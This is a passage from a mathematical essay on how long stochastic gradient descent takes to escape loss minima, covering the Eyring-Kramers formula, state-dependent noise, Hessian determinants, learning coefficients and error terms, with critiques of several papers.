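dX = −∇L dt + √( 2γL ∇²L(x)/M ) dW.

They simplified it with a random change of time. Let a clock τ run at speed L, so that dτ = L dt, and it ticks fast when the loss is high. Per tick, the drift is −∇L/L, which is −∇log L, and the factor L disappears from the noise:

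dX = −∇log L dτ + √( 2γ ∇²L(x)/M ) dW.

SGD thus moves over the surface log L under noise of constant strength, and the barrier becomes log L(z) − log L(x). With λₑ(x) for the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction and n for the number of directions whose curvature is not close to zero, their mean escape time is

2π/√( λₑ(x) |λ₁(z)| ) · [ L(z)/L(x) ]^( M/(γλₑ(x)) + 1 − n/2 ).

Bouchet and Reygner's formula gives the same exponent when all n curvatures at x are equal. The quasipotential log(L/L(x)) contributes M/(γλₑ), and the integral of F equals log[L(z)/L(x)], which contributes the 1. The determinants contribute −n/2 because the Hessian of log L at x and at z is the Hessian of L divided by the loss at that point.

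Two minima with the same barrier in loss can now have very different escape times. Let H = 0.02 for both, with γ = 0.1, M = 128, λₑ = 100 and n = 2, so that the exponent is 12.8. If L(x) is 0.02, the loss doubles during the climb and the factor is 2^12.8, or about 7,100. If L(x) is 0.002, the loss reaches 11 times its starting value and the factor is about 2 × 10¹³. An ordinary exponential with the noise strength measured at x would give e^12.8, or about 360,000, in the first case. It overstates the escape time because it ignores that the noise strengthens during the climb. The two forms agree when H is small compared with L(x), because log(1 + H/L(x)) is close to H/L(x).

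The "power law" in the title of their paper is a power of the ratio of losses. The learning rate γ is in the exponent, so the escape time still grows exponentially with M/γ, although *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the result as a power law in the learning rate. The dependence on batch size and learning rate is the same as Dai and Zhu's, but the barrier is defined differently.

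A related model gives the same result. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, let the gradient variance be a constant plus a term that grows in proportion to L − L(x). In one dimension, the exponential in the escape time then becomes

(1 + H/(κε))^(κ − 1/2),

where ε is the noise strength at the minimum and κ is the curvature there divided by γ times the variance of the curvature from batch to batch. For large κ this tends to e^(H/ε). They stress that the time is polynomial in the barrier height. But κ is proportional to M/γ while κε depends on neither M nor γ, so this expression too is exponential in M/γ. Their measurements on a plain convolutional network and on ResNet-18 support the growing noise: the total gradient variance rose roughly with the square of the distance from the minimum.

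The number of steep directions, n, also matters. The exponent in Mori and colleagues' formula reaches zero at n = 2(M/(γλₑ) + 1), about 28 in the example, and they conclude that SGD cannot stay in a minimum with more steep directions than this. The criterion can be checked independently for a bowl with equal curvatures. The stationary density there would be proportional to L to the power −(1 + M/(γλₑ)), and L grows with the square of the distance from the minimum. When n is at or above the threshold, the integral of this density is infinite, so no stationary distribution exists.

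### What Mori and colleagues measured

Mori and colleagues' derivation assumes that the size of an example's error is unrelated to the gradient of the network's output. To check this, they trained a network to separate even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images, and compared the eigenvalues of the covariance with and without this assumption at the start, after 50 epochs and after 500. All but the extremely small eigenvalues agreed. In larger networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, though not early on.

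Because it is hard to tell when a network crosses a saddle, they tested the escape time without a barrier. They measured how long the loss took to exceed a threshold and used the threshold in place of L(z). In linear regression, where the loss surface is a single bowl, the mean time over 100 runs followed the predicted power of the threshold for several values of n. They then pretrained a network with ten hidden neurons until its loss settled near 0.035, and continued training with batches of 10 at several learning rates. The time again rose as a power of the threshold. The exponent matched the prediction when they took λₑ to be the largest curvature, 95.6, and set n to 9. They could only estimate n as roughly 10, so they in effect fitted its exact value.

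These results are good evidence that noise grows with the loss inside a valley. They do not show that it keeps growing in the same way up to a saddle, or that the escape direction is the steepest one. A run that only has to exceed a loss threshold will do so where the noise is strongest, but changing valleys requires crossing a pass, which may lie in a different direction.

If L(x) tends to zero while L(z) stays fixed, the ratio of losses and the escape time both grow without bound. At γ = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in L(x) would multiply the fitted network's escape time by about nine million. At L(x) = 0, the network fits every example exactly, so every single-example gradient is zero and no batch can move the parameters, although a formula with constant ε would still predict an escape.

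A penalty on large weights gets around this limit by keeping the errors from vanishing, so some noise remains even at a minimum. Large steps can also cause escape without noise. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives a one-parameter example without batch noise in which gradient descent settles in a sharp local minimum at a small learning rate γ but leaves it for a broader, global one at a larger γ. It leaves because the curvature exceeds the stability limit 2/γ, which does not depend on the barrier height.

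### A barrier measured from escape times

Ersoy and Wiesner tested the exponential dependence on M/γ in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026). Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after training seems to have stalled, and they propose that the network spends the delay waiting to cross a barrier. They trained a network of three linear layers and 170 parameters on data with two features, with a penalty on the squared weights. The network started with only the stronger feature learned, and they counted the epochs until the test error dropped. They used batches of 64 and did 50 runs at each of five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in M/γ, with R² = 0.991.

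The slope gave the barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 mentioned earlier, about 50 times the computed 0.003. The high-dimensional corrections that they blame for the gap come from the curvatures in the other 169 directions. This explanation fails, because the logarithm of the escape time is

log(prefactor) + H/ε,

and a prefactor that does not depend on ε moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The correction they add to the barrier is proportional to the temperature, so it turns into a constant as soon as one divides by the temperature. It also has the wrong sign. They assume that the saddle is broader than the minimum, and by the Eyring-Kramers formula a broad pass shortens the wait.

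The noise scale is a better candidate. The line gives only the ratio H/ε, so an ε 50 times too large makes the barrier estimate 50 times too high. Ersoy and Wiesner set the scale from the trace of the gradient covariance, which sums the variances in all 170 directions, but escape depends on the noise along the path. If the noise were isotropic, using the trace instead of the variance in one direction would make the estimate 170 times too high.

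The computed value needs correcting too. With their penalty of 0.32, the loss as a function of the strength s of the weaker feature is, up to a constant,

½(s − 0.8)² + 0.48 s^(2/3).

Its slope is zero where s − 0.8 + 0.32 s^(−1/3) = 0, which has the solutions s ≈ 0.093, the saddle, and s ≈ 0.34, the state that has learned the feature. The paper places the saddle at 0.41, which does not solve the equation. The barrier from s = 0 to the true saddle is 0.028, which differs from the fitted value by a factor of about five. The learned state, which the paper describes as the global minimum, is 0.020 higher than the trap at s = 0, and the barrier to leaving it is only about 0.009.

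The straight line is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. The escape times are in epochs, and an epoch at a tenth of the learning rate covers a tenth of the diffusion time. A process with no barrier, whose duration in epochs is proportional to 1/γ, would give R² = 0.91 at these five learning rates. The line also cannot show whether the barrier is in loss or log loss, because either would make the logarithm of the escape time linear in M/γ.

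An earlier theorem, from Wang and Jacot's *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), raises a further doubt. It concerns linear networks trained with a weight penalty to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. In these networks, SGD can jump from a minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank but has probability zero of jumping back. Near a low-rank minimum the data act only weakly on the missing features, and the penalty shrinks them faster than any sequence of batches can build them up. Learning a second feature raises the rank from one to two, which the theorem rules out. The theorem holds only for small enough penalties and learning rates, without saying how small, so it does not strictly contradict the observed escapes. But no finite H can represent a jump with probability zero, and Wang and Jacot conclude that approximating SGD by a diffusion with simple Gaussian noise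 is inadequate here.

### Do trained networks face barriers at all?

*Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimates barriers by running pairs of copies of the same diffusion and measuring how long each pair takes to meet. A small network with 31 parameters, fitted to 100 data points, had a much higher barrier than two larger networks. It sometimes ended in a poor local minimum, while the larger ones found a good fit from every start tried. Barannikov and colleagues computed the smallest increase in loss needed to leave each minimum, for networks with up to three hidden layers. All the minima and their saddles lay in a small part of the loss range, near the bottom, and moved lower as the networks became deeper.

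Some models provably have no loss barriers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves that in tree tensor networks, which generalize linear networks, a path of never-increasing loss leads from any suboptimal point to a lower loss, provided the network can represent the target. Some of these targets are still extremely slow to learn, and the paper suggests very flat saddles as a cause. A long plateau in training is therefore not evidence of a barrier. The result does not extend to ordinary networks, some of which provably have non-global local minima.

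*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) is the best-known evidence on barrier height for large image classifiers. Its method connects two trained solutions with a chain of points, then moves the points to reduce the loss along the chain. The communication height is the lowest maximum loss over all paths between the solutions, so the highest loss on any one path is an upper bound. These bounds were "astonishingly close" to the loss at the solutions. During training, the loss dropped below the average saddle loss only after 52% to 78% of the epochs, depending on the network.

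Whether such a pass is low enough to ignore depends on the units. A rise of 0.01 hardly shows on a plot of the training loss, but at ε = 1/512 it is about five times the noise strength and multiplies the wait by 167. The factor can be even larger when the barrier is measured in log loss. If two solutions have a loss of 0.0001 and the path between them peaks at 0.01, the barrier in loss is still about 0.01, but the loss at the peak is 100 times the loss at the solutions. With the exponent of 12.8 from the earlier example, that multiplies the wait by about 10²⁶. Low-loss paths therefore rule out high barriers only if the noise does not fade as the loss approaches zero.

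Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that curvature can be another obstacle on such paths. They used the same method to connect solutions of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, so the "minima" where training had stopped were not minima of the training loss. But the curvature rose sharply towards the middle of each path. When they started SGD partway along a path and projected it back onto the path every 15 steps, it drifted to the nearer end, even along one stretch where the loss rose. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes it.

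A valley that narrows along its length explains the drift. Let the loss be ½g(s)t², with s the position along the valley floor and t the distance from it. Noise keeps t² at about ε/g on average, and the slope of the walls then pushes s towards smaller g, as if the floor had the height

(ε/2) log g(s).

The apparent height, (ε/2) log g, is proportional to ε, so dividing it by ε cancels the noise in the exponent and leaves a factor of √g. (Di Carlo and colleagues give ε log g, which omits the factor ½ in the loss.) A narrow stretch of the path therefore lengthens the escape time through the prefactor, by the same factor at every batch size. If the curvature doubles in 100 directions, this factor is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

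Without the projection, SGD left the path in other directions, so in ordinary training it may not follow these paths between solutions. In a second experiment without this constraint, Di Carlo and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same sequence of batches for k epochs and on different sequences afterwards, then examined the straight line between the two trained networks in each pair. For small k, the loss varied more along the line than the largest curvature did. For larger k, the loss barrier had mostly disappeared, but a bump in the curvature remained.

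## Hessian determinants: the width of the minimum and of the pass

A narrow stretch of a path can delay SGD without raising the loss, because the Eyring-Kramers formula compares widths as well as heights. With the curvatures written out, the prefactor is

2π √( λ₂(z)⋯λ_d(z) / ( |λ₁(z)| · λ₁(x)⋯λ_d(x) ) ).

As the derivation showed, the expected exit time depends on the ratio of the well's volume to the pass's cross-section, so it is longer for a wider well and shorter for a wider pass. Berglund adds that it is also longer when |λ₁(z)| is smaller, which means a longer pass.

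In the two-parameter example, the mean escape time at ε = 0.05 was 659, with a curvature of 3 in the second direction at both the minimum and the saddle. Raising that curvature to 12 at the saddle alone makes the pass half as wide and doubles the time to 1,318. Raising it to 12 at the minimum alone halves the time to 330.

In many dimensions these factors multiply. If 1,000 directions are each 1% stiffer at the minimum than at the saddle, the escape time falls by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. With a barrier of 0.02 and ε = 1/256, the exponential e^(H/ε) is 167, so the 1% difference in curvature nearly cancels it. Halving the noise raises the exponential to 28,000 but leaves the determinants' factor at 145, so the exponential dominates as ε goes to zero. But in a network with 15 million parameters, the size of Dai and Zhu's largest, an average difference of less than one part in a million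 is enough for a factor of 145. Nobody can measure curvatures that precisely, so the absolute escape time of a large network is practically impossible to calculate from this formula.

### The determinant as a measure of sharpness

Dai and Zhu proposed the determinant as part of a debate about what "sharp" should mean. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had argued that most notions of flatness fail for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), because these networks have equivalent copies at arbitrarily sharper minima.

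One unit is enough to see how. With incoming weight a > 0 and outgoing weight b, it turns the input 1 into ab. If the target is 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²,

which is zero along the whole curve ab = 1. The Hessian on this curve has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. At (1, 1) the larger curvature is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is about 100, although both networks give the same output for every input. For networks of several linear layers, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) likewise proves that the largest curvature at a minimum can be arbitrarily high if one weight matrix is small enough.

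The determinant is zero at both points, so it can't be used to rank them. The same happens in any ReLU network without a penalty on the weights, because a continuous rescaling that leaves the function unchanged always creates a flat direction. Multiplying only the nonzero curvatures does not solve the problem. For example, in a network with one hidden layer that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes, each hidden neuron has 785 incoming parameters, counting its bias, and 10 outgoing weights. Multiplying one neuron's incoming parameters by 1.01 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 leaves the function unchanged, but if such rescalings are the only source of zero curvatures, the product of the nonzero curvatures falls by a factor of about five million.

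Dinh and colleagues argued against flatness as an explanation of generalization. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same objection would count against gradient-based training. Escape is a motion through parameter space, so its duration may well depend on the scale of the weights. However, the curvatures at a single point cannot determine the mean escape time, because it depends on the whole valley. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), for example, lie on the floor of one valley with no barrier between them, and a diffusion can move from one to the other before it leaves.

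A penalty on large weights removes the flat direction. Adding (μ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss leaves a single minimum with positive a and b, at a = b = √(1 − μ), with curvatures 2 − 2μ and 2μ. The determinant is now positive and, for small μ, roughly proportional to μ. Halving μ would therefore multiply the estimated escape time by about √2 for each such direction, provided the saddle stays the same. With 1,000 hidden neurons and one such direction per neuron, the factor would be about 2⁵⁰⁰, which is far too large for such a slight change to the loss.

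### When curvatures are close to zero

*Flatness is a False Friend* notes, citing several earlier measurements, that large networks have many curvatures at or near zero. These curvatures push the determinant at x towards zero and the estimated time towards infinity, because Laplace's method replaces the loss with a parabola that is far too wide along nearly flat directions.

Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λ₁(x)t² + ¼t⁴ with λ₁(x) = 0.0001, and let ε = 1/256. The parabola alone gives the well an effective width of √(2πε/λ₁(x)), or 15.7. The actual integral of e^(−L/ε) along this direction is only 0.64, because the quartic term confines the diffusion to a much narrower range. The classical formula uses the parabola's width, so it overstates the escape time 24-fold. With a hundred such directions, it would overstate the time by a factor of about 10¹³⁹.

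The mass of the well, ∫ e^(−L/ε) dθ, is finite throughout, so Wang and Zhu keep it and compute it from volumes instead of curvatures.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(s) be the volume of the region around the floor of the well where the loss is less than s above the floor. For small s, the full version of the power law mentioned earlier is

V(s) ≈ c s^λ (log 1/s)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m the multiplicity. (From here on, λ without a subscript is this exponent, and λᵢ is still a curvature.) Both come from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings describe the same distribution. Some two-parameter losses, restricted to a square around the origin, show what the numbers mean:

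| Loss | Zero curvatures at the origin | Volume below s | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(u² + v²) | 0 | 2πs | 1 | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | 1 | proportional to s^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1 |
| u² | 1 | proportional to s^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 2 | proportional to s^(1/2) log(1/s) | 1/2 | 2 |

An ordinary minimum has λ = d/2 and m = 1. A flatter well has a smaller λ, because its volume shrinks more slowly as the height s falls. The second and third losses have the same Hessian rank but different learning coefficients, so counting the flat directions does not measure how degenerate a solution is. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) make the same point about neural networks in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. The logarithm in the last row appears because two lines of minima, u = 0 and v = 0, cross. Near the crossing, the loss stays low over a larger area than either line alone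 would produce.

In Bayesian learning, where the data turn a prior distribution over parameters into a posterior, the expected generalization error after n examples is λ/n to leading order. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to SGD. Wang and Zhu use only its description of volumes, which depends on the loss surface and so holds for any learning method.

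### The escape time from a singular well

Wang and Zhu consider a diffusion with constant isotropic noise that starts in one well of zero loss and has to reach a second one. Each well may be a single point, a curve or a more complicated set, and the Hessian's rank may vary along it. The pass is an ordinary saddle z. In full, their law for the mean escape time as ε goes to zero is

C ε^(λ−d/2) (log 1/ε)^(m−1) e^(H/ε),

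with the constant

C = c Γ(λ + 1) √|det ∇²L(z)| / ( |λ₁(z)| (2π)^(d/2−1) ),

where Γ is the gamma function. Only the starting well's λ, m and c enter. As ε falls, an ordinary well shrinks at the same rate as the pass. A flat well shrinks more slowly, so at low noise it holds more mass relative to the pass and the wait grows by an extra power of 1/ε.

The proof again divides a mass by a capacity. For the mass, write e^(−L/ε) as the integral of e^(−s/ε)/ε over all heights s above L. Exchanging the order of integration gives

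∫ e^(−L/ε) dθ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−r) V(εr) dr.

Inserting the volume law turns the right side into cε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) times the integral of e^(−r) r^λ, which is Γ(λ + 1).

The capacity should depend on the saddle alone, but this is harder to prove when a well has a complicated shape. The upper bound needs a trial function that equals 1 around the first well and 0 around the second, with almost all of its Dirichlet energy at the pass. Wang and Zhu cut a small box around z out of the region where the loss is at most L(z). Because they assume that L is analytic, the rest of the region has finitely many connected pieces. No piece can touch both wells, since a path inside it would then connect them without passing through z. The pieces are a positive distance apart, so the trial function can drop from 1 to 0 in the gaps between them. The loss in those gaps exceeds L(z) by a fixed amount, so the Boltzmann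 factor makes their contribution negligible. The lower bound uses one-dimensional problems on lines through the box, as Bovier and colleagues did. Wang and Zhu let ε go to zero with the box fixed, then shrink the box.

They also prove that the mean escape time is the same to leading order from every starting point in the valley that stays a fixed distance below the pass. Points on one connected floor therefore share this time to leading order, even if their curvatures are very different.

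For an isolated ordinary minimum, the region below height s is an ellipsoid, with

c Γ(d/2 + 1) = (2π)^(d/2) / √det ∇²L(x).

Substituting this into C with λ = d/2 and m = 1 cancels all but one factor of 2π and recovers the Eyring-Kramers formula.

### A well with a logarithm

Wang and Zhu work out an example with two periodic parameters, u and v:

L(u, v) = (1 − cos u)²(1 + cos u) e^(½ sin u) + (1 − cos u)(1 − cos v).

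The starting well is the circle u = 0, and the target is the point (π, 0). The curvature of the loss across the circle at (0, v) is 1 − cos v, which is zero at v = 0. Near (0, 0) the loss is about u⁴/2 + u²v²/4, and the volume of the region where the loss is below s is about 2√s log(1/s), so λ = ½, m = 2 and c = 2.

There are two ways around the u-circle from the well to the target. The factor e^(½ sin u) makes the one through negative u lower, and the only pass on it lies at about (−1.975, 0). Solving their equations numerically gives a barrier of 0.744, curvatures of −1.95 and 1.39 at the saddle, and a mean escape time of about

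1.50 ε^(−1/2) log(1/ε) e^(0.744/ε).

At ε = 0.05 the prefactor is 20 and the mean escape time is about 58 million.

The leading formula is inaccurate at ε = 0.05. Integrating the mass to the next order replaces log(1/ε) with log(1/ε) + 6.8. Since log(1/ε) is only 3.0 at this noise level, the leading formula is too small by a factor of more than three. The error would not fall to 10% until ε was about 10⁻³⁰. Wang and Zhu warn that logarithmic corrections can make the leading term converge slowly, and they give no bound on the error.

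### What the theorem leaves out

The parameters in the theorem lie on a torus, so each is periodic, like an angle, and every volume is finite. Without this assumption, volumes can be infinite. For example, the curve ab = 1 extends to infinity, and the region where ½(ab − 1)² is below any given height has infinite area. Wang and Zhu say that unbounded parameters would require both a loss that rises far from the origin and estimates of how quickly the diffusion returns from there. The theorem also assumes that L is analytic, and rectified linear units violate this assumption.

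The volume law also has to hold at heights near λε, which contribute most of the integral for the mass. With λ = 50 and ε = 1/256, λε is about 0.2, ten times the barrier of 0.02 in the earlier examples. The shape of the well close to its floor may then be a poor guide to its mass.

The assumption of an ordinary saddle is the most restrictive for networks. Unless the weights involved are zero, a rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged moves a saddle along a curve of equivalent saddles, just as it moves a minimum along a curve of equivalent minima. The pass therefore has flat directions and is not a single point.

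### Flat saddles

Berglund and Gentz (2009), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, treat the case where the flat direction lies at the pass. They consider isolated saddles and again divide a mass by a capacity. They point out that flat minima are easier to handle, because only the integral for the mass has to be redone.

The effect depends on which direction is flat. If the loss falls away from the saddle like −Ct⁴ along the route, the crest is long and level. In the one-dimensional derivation, the outer integral becomes

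e^(L(z)/ε) · (Γ(1/4)/2) · (ε/C)^(1/4)

instead of e^(L(z)/ε) √(2πε/|L″(z)|). The prefactor is then proportional to ε^(−1/4), and the wait lengthens as the noise falls. If the loss instead rises like Ct⁴ in one direction across the pass, the pass is wide and the prefactor is proportional to ε^(1/4). Each further quartic direction across the pass contributes another factor of ε^(1/4). Still flatter directions bring the exponent closer to −½ along the route, or to ½ for each direction across it.

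These powers can offset those from a flat minimum. A quartic direction at x lowers λ by ¼ and multiplies the escape time by ε^(−1/4), while a quartic direction across the pass multiplies it by ε^(1/4). If 1,000 directions are quartic at the minimum and none are quartic across the pass, doubling the batch size multiplies the escape time by 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, in addition to the change in e^(H/ε). If the same 1,000 directions are also quartic across the pass, the extra factor is 1. Wang and Zhu's power of ε therefore applies to a network only if its minima are flatter than its passes, and a low learning coefficient at the minimum is not evidence that they are.

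A curvature does not have to be exactly zero for this to matter. Berglund's review treats a direction across the pass along which the loss is ½λ₂(z)t² + Ct⁴, where λ₂(z) may shrink to zero. The classical prefactor still holds up to a bounded factor if one replaces λ₂(z) with

λ₂(z) + √(2εC).

For C = ¼ and ε = 1/256, the second term is 0.044, so a curvature well below this has nearly the same effect as zero curvature. When λ₂(z) turns negative, the saddle splits into two passes, and once they are far enough apart, the second pass halves the expected time to leave the minimum.

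### SGD at degenerate minima

All these results require noise of constant strength in every direction, which SGD does not have where the loss is flat. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) shows the difference in experiments on losses with one or two parameters. The model multiplies its input by a polynomial Q(w) and is trained on labels that are pure noise, so the loss is Q(w)² up to constants.

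The first loss was (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, which has an ordinary minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀. The 10,000 runs started at random points between the two minima, with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Nearly all had reached the degenerate minimum within 500 steps, and the share still at the ordinary one fell exponentially with time.

A constant escape rate produces exponential decay, but these runs did not escape as the Eyring-Kramers formula describes. The gradient on any batch is Q′(w) times a random number. Q′ is zero at the top of the barrier, so every batch gradient vanishes there, and a diffusion with this noise would never reach the top. SGD gets across only because a finite step can jump over it. The essay also suggests that escape happens by jumps, in which a rare batch moves the parameter up the slope and the steep gradient there moves it across the barrier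 on the next step.

Instability probably helps SGD leave the ordinary minimum at −w₀. Gradient descent with this learning rate becomes unstable at a curvature of 200. The curvature at −w₀ is 336 for the loss Q², or 168 if the loss includes the factor ½ that the essay uses elsewhere. With the loss Q², the ordinary minimum loses stability when w₀ exceeds 1.58, and the essay reports escapes above about 1.6. Instability would also explain why the curvature of the minimum affected the escape rate more than the barrier height did, and why batch size had only a small effect, although barrier height and batch size matter most in the Eyring-Kramers formula.

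In the second experiment the loss was (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶, so both minima were degenerate. No run that started in the basin of −w₀ left it, with or without momentum, although a Bayesian posterior would eventually concentrate on the flatter minimum at w₀. Q′ is zero at the minimum as well, so the noise shrinks to zero as SGD approaches it. With isotropic noise the escape time would be long but finite.

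Two further losses had a whole line of minima, w₁ = 0, with the most degenerate point at the origin:

- For (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², the loss curves upwards across the line. Batch noise pushed SGD off the line, and the slope of the valley walls then moved it towards the origin, where the valley is widest. The runs slowed down on the way and had not arrived after 5,000 steps.
- For (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the curvature across the line is zero too. SGD stopped near the line and its distance from the origin stayed constant, although no barrier stood in the way.

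This happens because the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point of these models, so a direction without curvature has no noise. Where the curvature is small but positive, the same proportionality removes the Hessian determinant at x from the formula for the escape time. Toy models that are linear in their input are weak evidence about networks, but *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports a related effect in trained deep networks. SGD is drawn to sets of parameters where neurons have vanished or duplicate one another, and it cannot leave such a set once inside.

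SGD may still partly resemble Bayesian sampling. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous medium, in which the degeneracy of the loss surface strongly affects the motion. They find that if SGD settles into a local steady state at all, then under reasonable settings that state is a tempered Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how accessible each region is.

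### Wells and learned behaviours

Wang and Zhu took their problem from an online research agenda on mathematics for AI safety. Solutions with the same training loss can behave differently in deployment. If each behaviour has its own well, the mean escape time is how long a learned behaviour lasts, on average, under continued noisy training.

Wang and Zhu stress that the link between wells and behaviours needs separate evidence from a model's predictions or internal representations. The two-weight example shows why if its ReLU is replaced with a linear unit, so that a and b can both be negative. The loss ½(ab − 1)² then has two wells, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, separated by an ordinary saddle at the origin with a barrier of ½. This matches the theorem's setting, except that the wells are infinitely long. Yet all the minima in both wells give the same function,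 so a crossing from one to the other would change nothing that a user could observe.

Researchers have begun to look for a link through the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of the solution that training has reached. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracks it while a language model trains and relates it to changes in the model's structure and behaviour. *Math for AI safety* describes sudden jumps in the estimate when new internal structure forms. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests the coefficient as one quantity that might distinguish training runs with qualitatively different outcomes. However, both wells in the two-weight example have the same coefficient by symmetry, and two wells with different behaviours could also share one.

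*Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics* (2026) avoids this step by starting from the behaviour. It takes a region of parameters that would cause a failure and bounds the probability that the diffusion is inside it at any given time during training, whether or not the region coincides with a well.

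## The error term in the formula

So far, "approximately" has stood between the mean escape time and the Eyring-Kramers formula. Bovier and colleagues made it precise: the true mean time divided by the predicted one is

1 + O(√ε |ln ε|) as ε → 0.

This means that for some constants C and ε₀, the ratio differs from 1 by at most C√ε |ln ε| whenever ε is below ε₀. The error is relative, so a 10% error is 2,100 steps on a wait of 21,000 steps and 350,000 steps on a wait of 3.5 million. The theorem gives no values for C and ε₀, which depend on the loss surface and the number of parameters d.

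The error term should be √(ε |ln ε|³). Barret, Bovier and Méléard (2009) note in *Uniform estimates for metastable transition times in a coupled bistable system* that the 2004 paper left out the power of 3 "by mistake". The 2004 proof also gives the corrected term, as does Berglund. At ε = 0.05, the correction raises the term from 0.67 to 1.16.

Neither number estimates the error, because the bound also depends on the constant C. If we multiply the loss and ε by 100, the diffusion follows the same paths 100 times as fast, and the ratio of true to predicted time stays the same. But √ε |ln ε| rises from 0.67 to 3.6, so C has to change to compensate. The bound limits how slowly the error can vanish as the noise weakens, but without C we can't use it to tell how large the error could be at a given noise strength.

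### Which ε the term refers to

In the 2004 theorem, ε is both the noise strength and the minimum radius of the balls that the target must include. Dai and Zhu took over the error term without keeping this meaning. Their 2018 paper does not define the ε in the term, and earlier uses the letter only for the random error of the batch gradient. In the 2021 revision, ε is a ball radius.

With two or more parameters, shrinking the balls at a fixed noise strength makes the formula less accurate, because the mean time to reach a ball grows without limit as its radius goes to zero. So ε cannot be only a radius, since shrinking the balls would then make the formula exact at any noise strength.

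Hu and colleagues mislabel the noise in another way by quoting the formula with ε = √γ, although their diffusion has ε = γ/2 when the batch gradient has unit variance. With ε = √γ, the escape time would grow like e^(H/√γ), which contradicts their theorem that it grows exponentially in 1/γ.

For SGD with isotropic noise, ε = γβ/(2M) in the error term. The formula therefore describes the diffusion more accurately when the batch is larger or the learning rate is smaller.

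The target's size still matters at realistic noise strengths. A ball of radius ε is large enough for the theorem because the time needed to find it inside the valley of y grows only like a power of 1/ε, and e^(H/ε) exceeds any such power once ε is small enough. But with ten parameters, curvatures of 1 and ε = 1/256, finding the ball takes about 2 × 10¹¹ units of time, while crossing a barrier of 0.02 takes about 1,000. Measuring the crossing time therefore requires a larger target.

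### Where the error comes from

The error comes from the terms that the quadratic approximations near x and z leave out. Bovier and colleagues drew a box around z with sides proportional to √(ε|ln ε|), in which the cubic terms are at most about (ε|ln ε|)^(3/2). Dividing by ε gives the error term.

This bound is loose because it doesn't account for the sign of the cubic terms. A cubic term raises the loss on one side of the minimum and lowers it by the same amount on the other, so its first-order effects cancel in the integral. The remaining error comes from the cubic term at second order and the quartic term at first order, and both contributions are proportional to ε.

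With one parameter, let L₂, L₃ and L₄ be the second, third and fourth derivatives at the minimum. The Gaussian integral for the mass of the well then gains the factor

1 + ε( 5L₃²/(24L₂³) − L₄/(8L₂²) ).

For the quartic double well L(u) = ¼(u² − 1)², the derivatives at u = −1 are 2, −6 and 6, and the factor is 1 + 0.75ε. At the saddle the cubic term is zero. The quartic term makes the crest broader than the parabola that replaces it, which contributes another 1 + 0.75ε. To first order, the mean escape time is therefore the classical value times

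1 + 1.5ε.

At ε = 0.05, the correction is 0.075, far less than the 0.67 from the original error term. Since H = ¼ here, the factor equals 1 + 0.375ε/H, which does not depend on the units of the loss.

The symmetry of this well also makes it easy to compute the exact mean time from −1 to 1. The double integral from the derivation of the formula splits into a product:

(1/2ε) · ∫ e^(−L/ε) du · ∫ e^(L/ε) du,

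where the first integral covers the whole line and the second runs from −1 to 1. Numerical integration gives:

| H/ε | ε | Formula | Exact mean time | Exact ÷ formula | 1 + 1.5ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 97,900 | 102,100 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 659 | 730 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 54.1 | 66.3 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 2.50 |

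At H/ε = 5, the formula is about 10% too low. A 10% error in the barrier height would change the estimate by a factor of about 1.6, so the error term is a minor concern for a well like this one.

The correction is much larger when a curvature is small, because L₂ appears in the denominators. If a direction has curvature 0.01 and a quartic term ¼t⁴, then L₄/(8L₂²) is 7,500. At ε = 1/256 the correction is −29, which is meaningless as a correction to 1. The expansion stops working once the curvature falls to about √ε, which is also where Berglund's modified prefactor for nearly flat saddles begins to apply.

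### Expansions in powers of ε

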